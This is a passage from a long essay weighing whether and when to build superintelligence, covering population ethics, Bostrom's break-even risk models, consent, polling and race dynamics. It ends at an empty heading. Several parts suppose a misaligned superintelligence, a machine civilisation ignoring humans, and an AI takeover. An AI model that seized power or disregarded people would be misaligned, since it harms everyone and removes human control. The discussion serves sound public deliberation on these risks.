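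Philosophers have applied this thought to humanity as a whole. Frick, for example, argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake, and Fanciullo compares this to how people value natural wonders and great works of art. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen contrasts this view with the idea that extinction is bad because it prevents so many happy lives.

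However, preserving humanity is different from preserving people. *'Humanity'* points out that in these arguments the word often seems to mean something independent of the individuals who make it up. Nesov's stingy superintelligence, which lets everyone die and restarts humanity later, would preserve humanity in that sense. Cohen's reasoning is more useful here if we apply it to each person, since each of us is a particular thing worth keeping. But Cohen didn't think we should preserve valuable things regardless of what we would have to give up. Even if one existing life counted as much as a million possible ones, the possible lives in the supercluster would still far outweigh the lives of everyone alive now, so his conservatism must be combined with rights or the asymmetry to protect existing people.

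His argument would be stronger against a gradual extinction in which nobody dies early. Samuel Scheffler argues in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* that people can care about most things only if they expect others to live after them. If Scheffler is right, ending humanity would harm the last generations even if every one of them lived to 90. The philosopher Toby Handfield agrees that the main reasons to keep the species going come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. But he expects impartial reasons to favour extinction eventually, which would leave our descendants with two conflicting duties.

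### Weighing strangers by what they share with us

Hendrycks tries to explain this loyalty to existing people with a formula rather than treat it as an exception to impartial morality. His theory, eigenism, takes a person or community u and multiplies every being's wellbeing, w, by its connectedness to u, called c:

$$S_u=\sum_i c_u(i)\,w(i)$$

Connectedness measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of one being's pattern, such as memories, values and relationships, another being carries. If many beings carry the same piece, they divide the credit for it. A mother may therefore save her own child before two strangers, and the mayor of Chicago may refuse to sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer for a blissful machine.

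This makes large numbers of strangers much less important. Suppose a community's members have an average wellbeing of 100 and carry its whole pattern between them, so it scores 100. If a tenth of the pattern is generic, such as a common language, newcomers who share only that tenth have a total connectedness of at most 0.1, however many arrive. If their lives are barely worth living, with a wellbeing of 1, they contribute at most 0.1 to the score between them. Their arrival lowers the community's score, because some of the credit for the generic part goes to them instead of to happier people.

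The ceiling limits the effect of numbers but not of happiness. If those newcomers each had a wellbeing of 2,000 and replaced the whole community, they would score a tenth of 2,000, or 200, and replacement would win. Shulman and Bostrom's super-beneficiaries could be exactly such newcomers. Hendrycks describes a variant that can block this replacement. It uses the logarithm of wellbeing for anyone irreplaceable. Death sets wellbeing to zero, where the logarithm falls to minus infinity, so no finite gain to others can make up for it. But to handle suffering, he replaces ln(w) with ln(w + 1). This equals zero when w is zero, so death no longer counts as an infinite loss and the protection is no longer absolute.

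Eigenism also gives different answers to different communities, so a machine civilisation that shared almost nothing with humanity could use the same formula to justify ignoring us. Hendrycks would try to prevent this by building close, private relationships between particular people and AIs, so that an AI that destroyed its human companion would lose part of itself. This might protect people with such companions, but it gives AIs much less reason to protect anyone who never had one.

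### A small share for humans

Shulman and Bostrom think people and digital minds could avoid most of this conflict by dividing resources very unequally. They compare three policies: giving humans everything, giving super-beneficiaries everything, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. On the total view, the third policy is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They think it might also be more than 90 per cent as good for humans as keeping everything.

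They are probably right about the humans. The Virgo Supercluster is so large that 0.01% of it is a billion stars, or one for every eight people now alive. Even if humans kept only a billionth of the supercluster, they would have ten thousand stars. Each person would then have over 20 million times as much power as all of humanity uses today, and it's hard to think what anyone would do with more.

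But a billionth still looks like a great deal to someone who strictly maximises the total, as Bostrom's 2003 estimates show.

| What they divide | Minds it could support at once | Minds on a billionth of it | For each person now alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun's output, for digital minds | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁶ | 1.25 million |
| The supercluster, for biological people | 10²³ | 10¹⁴ | 12,500 |
| The supercluster, for digital minds | 10³⁸ | 10²⁹ | 1.25 × 10¹⁹ |

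The humans' share, a billionth of the Sun, could support ten million billion minds, so a strict maximiser has no reason to use it for only eight billion. It makes no difference that the share is a tiny fraction of the whole, just as a charity shouldn't let a village starve because the village is a tiny fraction of the world. The maximiser might still leave humans their share to avoid a fight, but only until the machines were secure.

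The small sacrifice needed to spare people is therefore decisive only for someone whose moral view puts an upper limit on value or contains more than one principle. If a vast civilisation is already nearly as good as it can be, making it a billionth larger adds almost nothing. Someone who cares about the total but also believes in human rights can respect those rights while losing hardly any of the total. Someone who gives existing people extra weight can also justify sparing them, provided the weight is large enough or the value of additional minds levels off.

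### What to do when nobody knows which view is right

Some enthusiasts describe the arrival of higher minds as an ascent. Anyone who holds the total view can value such an ascent without giving special weight to the people alive at the time, but they must accept the Repugnant Conclusion and, in principle, the death of everyone they love if it brought the ascent one second sooner. They still count existing people, but eight billion lives hardly affect a sum that includes 10³⁸. Someone who left those lives out altogether would have to value intelligence itself rather than anyone's wellbeing, as Verdon appears to, and so be content with a universe in which nobody felt anything.

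Most people should not be certain of any of these theories, so they need a way to decide while unsure. One method is to multiply the value of an outcome on each theory by the probability that the theory is correct, then add the results. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure of a person-affecting view and 1 per cent sure of the total view, and must choose between eight billion existing lives and the 10¹⁴ biological lives that a billionth of the supercluster could support. If both theories measure lives on the same scale, the existing people count for about 8 billion and the possible people for a trillion. The possible people therefore outweigh the existing people by more than a hundred to one, despite the total view having only a 1 per cent chance of being correct.

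The theory that favors future minds prevails only because it assigns larger values to what is at stake. Someone who gave even a tiny probability to a theory on which killing the innocent is infinitely bad would have to follow that theory instead. Always following whichever theory assigns the largest values is a poor way to handle doubt.

Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord have suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has seats in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain. The person-affecting delegates would care most about the safety of people now alive, and the total view's delegates would care most about distant galaxies, so they could easily agree. Even a small person-affecting party could probably secure Earth, because it would ask for little and could offer its votes on everything else. Shulman and Bostrom similarly think it more plausible that moral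 uncertainty calls for reserving some resources for existing people than for giving everything to super-beneficiaries.

Uncertainty is also a reason to protect the living before deciding how many minds to create. A civilisation can fill the supercluster with digital minds later, but it can't bring back the people it has killed. If the future could last a billion years, spending a thousand years on these questions would use up about a millionth of it. That would be plenty of time to find out whether the machines feel anything.

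This compromise would be easier to reach than to maintain, since the digital minds would eventually be able to take the humans' share. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating digital minds that want humans to keep their share. Many of us would object to parents who altered their children's genes to make them obedient, and designing minds to accept an unequal division seems uncomfortably similar. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, and that a mild wish to respect the existing population needn't make it unhappy or interfere with its other goals.

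## Would people alive now gain more from haste or from delay?

Everyone alive today would die long before the end of a thousand-year delay for careful thought. If a superintelligence could cure ageing, they would have good reason to want it soon, but also good reason to wait, since it might kill them all.

Bostrom weighs these reasons in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). In his earlier work on astronomical waste, he argued that safety mattered far more than speed because so many future lives were at stake. In the new paper he takes a person-affecting view and counts only people who already exist. He also sets aside digital minds, aliens and other matters that most educated people would find outlandish.

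Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a risky operation. Without it she will probably die within months, although her risk on any one day is small. The operation could kill her at once or give her many healthy years. She also has to decide when to have it, because a better surgeon may come along while her heart gets worse. Some writers compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette instead, which Bostrom thinks is misleading because people aren't safe if they refuse to play. About 170,000 die every day. He says one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", in answer to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

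Unlike a patient's death in surgery, however, a failed superintelligence might leave nobody alive. Much of the criticism of the paper is based on this difference.

### How a 97 per cent risk can look acceptable

Suppose people have R years left on average without superintelligence, and L years if they launch one and it goes well. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. If x is the chance of that catastrophe, launching gives people (1 − x)L years on average, so it raises their life expectancy when

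$$x<1-\frac{R}{L}$$

Bostrom sets R at 40 and L at 1,400, which gives a break-even risk of about 97 per cent. At a risk of 96 per cent, launching would raise the average remaining lifespan from 40 years to 56, although by far the most likely result is that everyone would die the same day.

He gets 40 by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from life expectancy at birth, about 73. That figure is slightly low, because anyone who has reached 30 has already survived childhood, but using 45 would only reduce the break-even risk to 96.8 per cent. The 1,400 comes from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, which is between 0.05 and 0.08 per cent a year. If that rate never rose with age, people would live about 1,400 years on average.

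The answer depends much more on L. If superintelligence gave people 100 years instead of 1,400, the break-even risk would be 60 per cent, and if it gave them 60, 33 per cent. Nobody knows whether even a superintelligence could keep human bodies that healthy for centuries, but a modest chance of it is enough to make the break-even risk high. If a successful launch had a one in ten chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise left them with 40, L would average 176 and the break-even risk would be 77 per cent. With a one in a hundred chance, it would be 25 per cent.

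The sum also treats a year in the distant future as worth as much as next year. Many people care less about distant years, which economists represent with a discount rate. At 3 per cent a year, which Bostrom calls a medium rate, his 1,400 years are worth about 33 undiscounted years and his 40 are worth 18. The break-even risk then falls to 44 per cent, less than half the headline figure. If life after superintelligence were also twice as good as life now, the break-even risk would rise to 72 per cent.

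### How long to wait

People can also launch later, when safety research has made launching less dangerous. Bostrom's next model assumes that this research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion every year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the reduction in launch risk is greater than the risk of dying in the meantime.

Suppose the risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting removes 2 percentage points. In Bostrom's model the average person has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during that year and so losing an 80 per cent chance of a very long life, which also comes to 2 percentage points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel out, and the best delay is only eight months. In general it is

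$$t^*=\frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

Here p₀ is the risk today, m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk (about 0.105 if the risk falls by a tenth each year). If the expression in brackets is 1 or less, people should launch at once.

Very slow and very fast progress in safety both favour an early launch. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, people should launch immediately if safety improves by 1 per cent a year, because waiting gains them so little. They should wait 9.4 years if it improves by 10 per cent, 3.9 years if it improves by 50 per cent, and about a year if it improves by 99 per cent. For a starting risk of 95 per cent and yearly progress of 1 per cent, Bostrom's table wrongly gives a wait of 14.3 years, when his formula gives 31.

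He then adds three complications. Discounting future years favours more delay because it reduces the value of a very long life, while a better quality of life after superintelligence favours haste. He also supposes that extra years are worth less to someone who already has many, so the value of x years is proportional to x to the power 0.74. Someone with this preference would refuse a coin toss between doubling her remaining life and dying immediately. The results below come from the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and assume that the risk falls by 10 per cent a year.

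| What the model includes | Wait if risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Discounting at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Also, life becomes twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Also, extra years lose value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

In the last row, people launch when the risk of extinction is still between 18 and 21 per cent. Health economists estimated the power 0.74 from choices about lives of ordinary length, so it may be weak evidence of how people would value their nine-hundredth year.

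The death rate in these models is a more serious problem. A constant rate of 2.5 per cent a year fits an average of 40 remaining years, but it implies that 200 million of the eight billion people alive today would die within a year. At the real rate of 170,000 deaths a day, the number is 62 million, or about 0.8 per cent. Most people alive now are likely to die decades from now, when they are old. A constant rate moves many of those deaths forward, which makes a short delay look more than three times as deadly as it is.

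If the starting risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, putting the real rate into Bostrom's formula raises the best delay from eight months to about eleven years and cuts the risk at launch from nearly 19 per cent to about 6. The delay should be slightly shorter, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. The correction matters less if people discount the future at 3 per cent and expect life to become twice as good, but they should still wait a little over two years, whereas the best delay in Bostrom's table is zero.

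### Reaching the capability quickly, then pausing

Safety research will probably progress unevenly. Bostrom expects it to be only moderately productive until somebody builds AGI, because researchers can't yet examine the system itself. Once it exists, they can test it under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to help with their research. He expects a burst of progress then, followed by slower gains as they run out of easy problems.

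In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 50 per cent. Research reduces it by 5 per cent a year until AGI arrives, then at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, 25 per cent a year for the next twelve, and 5 per cent a year after that. The risk is down to 39 per cent when AGI arrives. In the model, people then pause for 16 months, which brings it down to 20 per cent, before they launch.

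If people could have AGI immediately, their best choice under the same model would be to take it, pause for the same 16 months, and launch at a 26 per cent risk of extinction. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". People following it would accept six more percentage points of risk to get the benefits five years earlier.

The advice depends on the burst of progress, which is a guess. It also assumes that the builders can contain the system while they study it, and that they will pause before deploying it widely. If competition pushed them straight from building AGI to using it everywhere, their haste would have made AI less safe, and they would have skipped the pause that was supposed to make up for it.

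Bostrom discusses many ways a pause could go wrong. Work could move to less cooperative countries or into the military, computing power could build up and make later progress more sudden, and a temporary ban could become permanent. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to pause alone and use up its lead. But he puts today's leads at a few months, so a 16-month pause would probably require rivals to agree to it or a government to impose it.

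He also considers a pause whose length depends on safety tests. In his model, a system with a 30 per cent chance of causing catastrophe fails a test 30 per cent of the time, so one pass is weak evidence of safety but repeated failures strongly suggest danger. Tests always improve the expected result, sometimes by allowing an earlier launch. They only help if whoever controls the system is willing to act on a bad result.

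### The young and the old

Averages hide large differences between people. Suppose a 20-year-old has 60 years left and an 80-year-old has eight.

| What a successful launch gives | Break-even risk at 20 | On average | At 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years of remaining life | 95.7% | 97.1% | 99.4% |
| 100 years of remaining life | 40% | 60% | 92% |
| 20 more years than they would have had | 25% | 33% | 71% |

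They disagree even more about timing. Suppose again that the risk is 20 per cent, that a year's research would reduce it to 18 per cent, and that an 80-year-old has a 5 per cent chance of dying within the year. If people launch now, everyone has an 80 per cent chance of reaching the long life. If they wait a year, the 80-year-old's chance falls to 78 per cent and the 20-year-old's rises to almost 82 per cent.

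The young person has hardly any reason to hurry. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which she already has. If only length of life matters, she should wait as long as safety keeps improving and her body stays young. More than half the people in the world are under 35, so a policy that suits the average remaining lifespan may be too hasty for most of them.

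Bostrom acknowledges the conflict and works out what would follow if society gave priority to the worse off. Many people think a benefit matters more if it goes to someone badly off. The sick and the old may not live to see a later, safer launch, and people with miserable lives have less to lose and more to gain. Giving these groups extra weight would therefore favor an earlier launch.

But an 80-year-old has already had 60 more years than a 20-year-old, so it isn't obvious that she is the worse off of the two. Bostrom replies with an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30, and there is only one dose of a treatment that would let one of them live to 50. He doesn't think the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it just for having lived less time. This is persuasive when both people face the same early death, but an 80-year-old has already avoided dying young, and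 a 20-year-old could still die young if a launch went wrong.

Another view is that a life is complete at about 70, so that dying young is a tragedy but living much longer adds little. Bostrom accepts that this would justify a considerably longer wait. He thinks people find the view appealing because of the pain and loneliness of old age, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. Most very old people evidently want to go on living, but we can't infer from this how large a risk they would impose on their grandchildren to do so.

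A larger gap in his argument about the poor is that it assumes they would receive the treatments. He sets aside the question of who would gain most from AGI. If someone expected never to get any treatment, her R and L would be equal and her break-even risk would be zero. The girl in the Azerbaijani village would share the danger whether or not anyone sent her the medicine. The poor therefore have an interest in haste only if somebody has credibly promised to include them, and current promises to do so are weak.

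### What wealth alone would justify

Bostrom's gains come mostly from longer lives. In "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones started with an AI that only makes people richer. In his simplest model, it raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction for every year it runs. People can switch it off at any time and keep what they have gained. At the start, a year of life is worth six times what a person consumes in a year.

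Another year of running the AI brings 10 per cent more consumption and a 1 per cent risk of losing everything. People should therefore stop running it once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If γ is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before, and wellbeing has a ceiling.

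| γ | Years people should run the AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3-fold | 2% |

The acceptable risk falls from a third to a twenty-fifth when γ rises from 1 to 2, and economists use both values. If γ is 2, wellbeing can rise at most a sixth above its present level. People should then refuse a single gamble on instant and unlimited wealth if the risk of extinction is more than one in seven. If the gamble also doubled their remaining years, they could accept a risk of up to 57 per cent. As Bostrom notes, Jones also found that people should tolerate far more risk if AI lowers death rates.

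The case for haste therefore depends mainly on medicine, and superintelligence may not be the only way to get it. Bostrom agrees that an effective treatment for ageing, developed without superintelligence, could justify a much longer delay. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 per cent within five years, they might do well to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence, because they would run a smaller risk of dying during that wait than they now run in ten years. One critic fairly complains that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely such a treatment is. Narrower AI systems could speed up medical research, and every year they added to ordinary lives would weaken the argument for taking a large risk.

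### What people want besides more years

In *Full speed ahead!*, the statistician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom replaces people's actual preferences with a calculation of their wellbeing. He thinks an average person, asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, wouldn't say 95 per cent or even 1 per cent. They would probably find the question absurd. He also points out that he is an existing person who cares about future generations, so a paper about the interests of existing people ought to count that concern.

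Kulveit made a similar objection in the comments on the forum version. He said people want their children to have happy lives, the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting, but that people also love their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch. He thought AI might make the world easier to understand. He said humanity's survival belonged in a separate analysis, which he had planned but might never write.

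The first answer is reasonable, but the third leaves out something that existing people may value a great deal. It is fairly easy to add to the model. Suppose a catastrophe would cost a person E years' worth of value on top of her own death, because everyone and everything she cares about would be lost as well. The break-even risk becomes

$$x<\frac{L-R}{L+E}$$

If she cares about humanity's survival as much as about her own remaining 40 years, E is 40, and the break-even risk only falls from 97 per cent to 94, because the 1,400 years are worth far more than everything else. If she also discounts the future at 3 per cent a year, the break-even risk falls from 44 per cent to 28. Concern for humanity therefore changes the break-even risk most for people who don't place an enormous value on living for centuries.

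How much people care about humanity's future is hard to measure. One commenter said people care very little, citing falling birth rates and a survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. Another answered that governments plan for nuclear waste hundreds of years ahead, and that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive went on to live happily. Bostrom said governments spend far more on present citizens than on future ones and often leave the future ones with debts. He is probably right about spending, but people can care much more about themselves than about their descendants and still care whether humanity goes extinct.

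The same formula covers outcomes worse than death. If a misaligned superintelligence, or a dictator who controlled an aligned one, kept people alive for 1,400 years that were as bad as Bostrom's good years are good, E would be 1,400 and the break-even risk would be 49 per cent. But some people might survive a takeover, and Bostrom suggests in his conclusion that the tolerable chance of misalignment could then be as high as 100 per cent. Whether it could be that high depends on how the survivors would live. If half of humanity died and the rest had 1,400 good years, the average would be 700 years. If the survivors lived only as long as they would have anyway, the average would be 20 years, half of what people have now.

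### A bargain that kills 97 per cent

Bostrom mentions in a footnote that his risk figure can also stand for the fraction of humanity that dies. One critic used this to test the break-even calculation. Suppose that, instead of a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies, 97 per cent of people are certain to die and the other 3 per cent will live for 1,400 years. Most people would call this mass murder, but the calculation favours it. The 240 million survivors would have 336 billion years of life between them, while without the bargain eight billion people would have 40 years each, or 320 billion in total.

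Bostrom's gamble is arguably worse, because in the other bargain humanity survives for certain. If a lottery chose the victims, each person would have a 3 per cent chance of a very long life under either. Anyone who would reject the certain deaths therefore needs a reason to accept the gamble. They could say that in the gamble nobody chooses to kill anyone, and everyone shares the same fate. These are real moral differences, but a calculation that only adds up years of life leaves them out. It shows what an average person would gain from the gamble, but not whether anybody may take it on behalf of people who haven't agreed to it.

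### Analysis or advice?

Critics also dispute whether Bostrom is recommending haste. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #156 Part 2* covers the paper under the heading "A Very Bad Paper" and calls it highly disappointing. Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", because Bostrom can use it to disown any reckless policy based on his numbers. Häggström also says the thought of policymakers reading the paper gives him nightmares.

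Bostrom told the forum's commenters he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated morality, or one party in a moral parliament, and that philosophers often have to examine such parts separately, as he did for future generations in earlier papers. He also writes in the paper that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

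This is a good defence of Bostrom's calculations but a weaker one of how he presents them. His slogan "Swift to harbor, slow to berth" sounds like advice, and Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) repeated it in February by quoting the abstract. Bostrom also writes in the PDF that it is "clear" that people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon. In the forum version, which was still marked version 1.0 in August 2026, he calls this "plausible". "Plausible" is the better word because the claim depends on a cure for ageing that does not exist, access to it that is not guaranteed, and a risk that nobody can measure.

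## Have people agreed to this, and would a benevolent ruling AI serve them?

The consent of Bostrom's heart patient is enough for her operation, because it endangers nobody else. A company that launches a superintelligence risks everybody's life, and most people have never had a chance to refuse.

### What the public says

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, released the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The institute's poll from the same month, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), suggests that public support is far off.

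The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The survey defined "superhuman AI" as systems far better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, and said that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics extreme risks. Sixty-four per cent said such AI should never be developed, or only once people have confirmed that it is safe and controllable; 30 per cent chose "never". Only 16 per cent wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the institute's summary, reports that just 5 per cent chose "as quickly as possible".

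The institute has an obvious interest in these results, and some of the answers are hard to interpret. Seventy-three per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development. But people could support more than one policy, and regulating AI like ordinary software was also among the three most popular. Almost a quarter said the possible extinction of humanity was a bad reason not to develop superhuman AI. A few may have meant it, but others probably misread the double negative.

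Other American surveys suggest caution more than rejection. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in the same month and found mixed views of AI's risks and benefits. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters, most of whom preferred measures for safe deployment to either a ban or leaving companies alone. This is compatible with the October poll, in which about a third of adults wanted superhuman AI delayed until it was proven safe.

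Opinion varies widely between countries. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025, about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with only 16 per cent of South Koreans. In Britain, a YouGov poll in January 2025 for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict limits, found that 60 per cent favoured outlawing AI smarter than humans.

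None of these pollsters asked whether people wanted AI to govern them. Torres nevertheless writes that approximately 8.3 billion of the roughly 8.3 billion people on Earth do not want a superintelligence to take over. The closest test is a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, which asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about giving some of their national legislators' seats to an AI. Sixty per cent of Americans and 69 per cent of Britons were against it, but 51 per cent of Europeans overall were in favour, as were 75 per cent of the Chinese respondents. Many of those in favour may just have been annoyed with their politicians, and a few seats are much less than total control. Still, their answers are hard to reconcile with almost unanimous rejection. Torres is probably right that most people don't want a superintelligence in charge, but nobody has measured how many.

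### When may you risk somebody else's life?

Some people who build AI think the danger is very high. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told the BBC that there is a more than 10 per cent chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade, according to Erkan's Field Diary's *For AI leaders Doom is a form of hype!* (2026). He spoke after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking for himself, thinks that building AI as fast as possible would make the chance of a takeover roughly 50 per cent (Christiano and Wiblin, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026).

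A 10 per cent chance over ten years is about 1 per cent a year. Britain's Health and Safety Executive normally treats one in 10,000 a year as the highest risk an industry may impose on the public, so Hubinger's minimum is about a hundred times the British limit. He could easily be wrong, since nobody has a reliable way to calculate such a figure. But a company can't excuse itself by saying that its own experts may have exaggerated.

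People impose small risks on one another without asking. Every driver slightly endangers every pedestrian, and if each pedestrian had a veto, nobody could drive. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Traffic can meet this standard, because the pedestrian also rides in buses and may one day need an ambulance. Building superintelligence is harder to justify this way, because a few companies create the risk, everyone shares it, and whether an ordinary person gains depends on promises that nobody can yet enforce.

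Consent would settle the matter for anyone who gave it, but hardly anyone has. Paying $20 a month for a chatbot doesn't mean agreeing to a one in ten chance of extinction, and about two billion people are under 15 and too young to consent. Someone dying of cancer might object that she didn't consent to a ban either, and that refusing to build superintelligence could kill her. Her claim is strong, but she would die of the cancer even if the company building superintelligence didn't exist, while a healthy child killed by a failed launch would otherwise have lived.

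Surgeons may operate on an unconscious patient because she would almost certainly consent if she could. Similarly, an optimist might say that people would accept superintelligence if they understood what it offered. According to Torres, Coxon made a claim of this kind in an interview with Jon Stewart, suggesting that the public would eventually come to share his view. Stewart rejected the claim, and so does Torres.

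The October 2025 poll gives a rough idea of how understanding affects opinion. Bryson Gillette gave respondents a 16-question test on what AI can already do and sorted them by score.

| Respondents who agreed that | High score | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible extinction is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Replacing human decision-making is a good reason not to | 75% | 65% | 49% |
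| Ending disease, ageing and death is a good reason to develop it | 55% | 60% | 55% |

The people who scored highest were more worried, and no keener on the medical benefits. But among respondents who work in AI, 52 per cent supported unrestricted development, far more than in the general population. They may understand the technology better, or their jobs may incline them towards it. Either way, optimists can't claim that informed people would obviously agree.

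Even if most informed people would accept the gamble, each would be accepting it only for herself. The life expectancy calculations showed that an 80-year-old could reasonably take a risk that her granddaughter should refuse. The unconscious patient is also a poor precedent because surgeons have to guess what she wants, while companies and governments could ask most of the people they are endangering.

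The companies could not afford to compensate everyone for the risk at the rate American regulators use, which values preventing one death at roughly $13 million. At that rate, a 10 per cent risk of death would entitle each person to $1.3 million, and 8.3 billion people would be owed about $11 quadrillion, roughly 90 times the world's yearly output. People in poorer countries accept less money for small risks, which would lower the bill, but most people would demand a higher rate for a risk as large as one in ten. The companies would also have to pay in advance, because nobody could collect if the launch killed everyone. They might instead offer cures and a share of the wealth, which would be better than cash if the offer were binding, but this would do nothing for people who would rather keep the life they have.

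Democratic authorisation is the most realistic of the four, since voters and legislatures already approve risks that some citizens reject, such as those of nuclear power. A legislature could require proof of safety, set a maximum acceptable risk and decide who would receive the benefits. No legislature has permitted any company to risk human survival, and if the US Congress did, it would represent about 4 per cent of the people at risk. A majority also may not impose some risks on everyone else. If 51 per cent of a town voted to play Russian roulette with everyone in it, the other 49 per cent would have good reason to prevent it.

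### "If we stop, somebody else will build it"

Developers who admit the danger often argue that if they stopped, a more careless rival would take the lead and people would be less safe. Scott Alexander defends a version of this argument. He supports an international pause but opposes what he calls "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA), the view that AI companies worried about the danger must stop, and their worried employees must quit, whatever their rivals do. He thinks a pause probably won't happen, and that without one, survival may depend on having careful people inside the leading companies.

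Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe if a careful company stays out of the race, and a 15 per cent chance if it joins and wins. Even someone who never agreed to either risk would be better off if it joined. But adding a competitor could also make every company hurry. If that added seven percentage points, the risk would be 22 per cent, higher than if the company had stayed out. The company may also be wrong about being the careful one, since every company can believe this of itself and at most one is the most careful.

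Zvi Mowshowitz thinks, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have an extremely good reason to continue, and should ideally tell others to stop too. He also thinks quitting a lab while raising the alarm obviously works. Resignations like Coxon's do attract attention, but it is harder to tell whether they have made anything safer.

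The strongest part of the developers' answer is that a lone company can't stop a race. But a company that believes this should want a rule that binds all its rivals, and should accept one even if it would lose its lead. OpenAI seems to want something like this. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for shared standards so that whoever is more careful doesn't fall behind. They also recall that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, even though this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The pause shows that a leading company can stop for a while without waiting for its rivals, but not that it would stop for good.

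### The plan for 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes in detail an outcome that people who worry about the race might want. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, leads the nonprofit. Its previous scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in human extinction or in a permanent concentration of power. Its researchers describe the new scenario's "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction.

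In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if governments had done nothing. Instead, the United States and China reach an agreement that each can verify, and ban the runaway loops in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. The next decade is slower and more transparent. Researchers use it to solve alignment, while governments spread the benefits and keep a few people from acquiring unprecedented power, aims that Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox set out in their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. The planners also want developments during this period to be reversible. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, and people eventually hand power to AIs they have come to trust. Axios' *First look* (2026), which covered the plan's release in July, reports that the plan's researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

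Plan A would allow time to ask people for their consent, which the present race doesn't. But the United States and China contain only about a fifth of humanity, and the Chinese government doesn't answer to voters. Asking at the end of the decade could also be too late, and a vote before it began would count for more. Even with the slowdown, only 8 per cent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. If institutions look after people partly because they need them, people would already have lost much of their bargaining power by the time they were asked to give up the rest.

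Torres objects that supporters of this future haven't thought through the transition from a world run by people to one run by AI. If billions of people reject rule by AI, they may resist it, and Torres asks in the essay's title whether the singularity could "foment war". Torres presents this as a hypothesis and personally supports only debate and persuasion. War would be much less likely if most people came to like the plan, as its proponents hope. An attempt by one government to impose the plan on the others would make war much more likely.

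### Is the president a kind of dustman?

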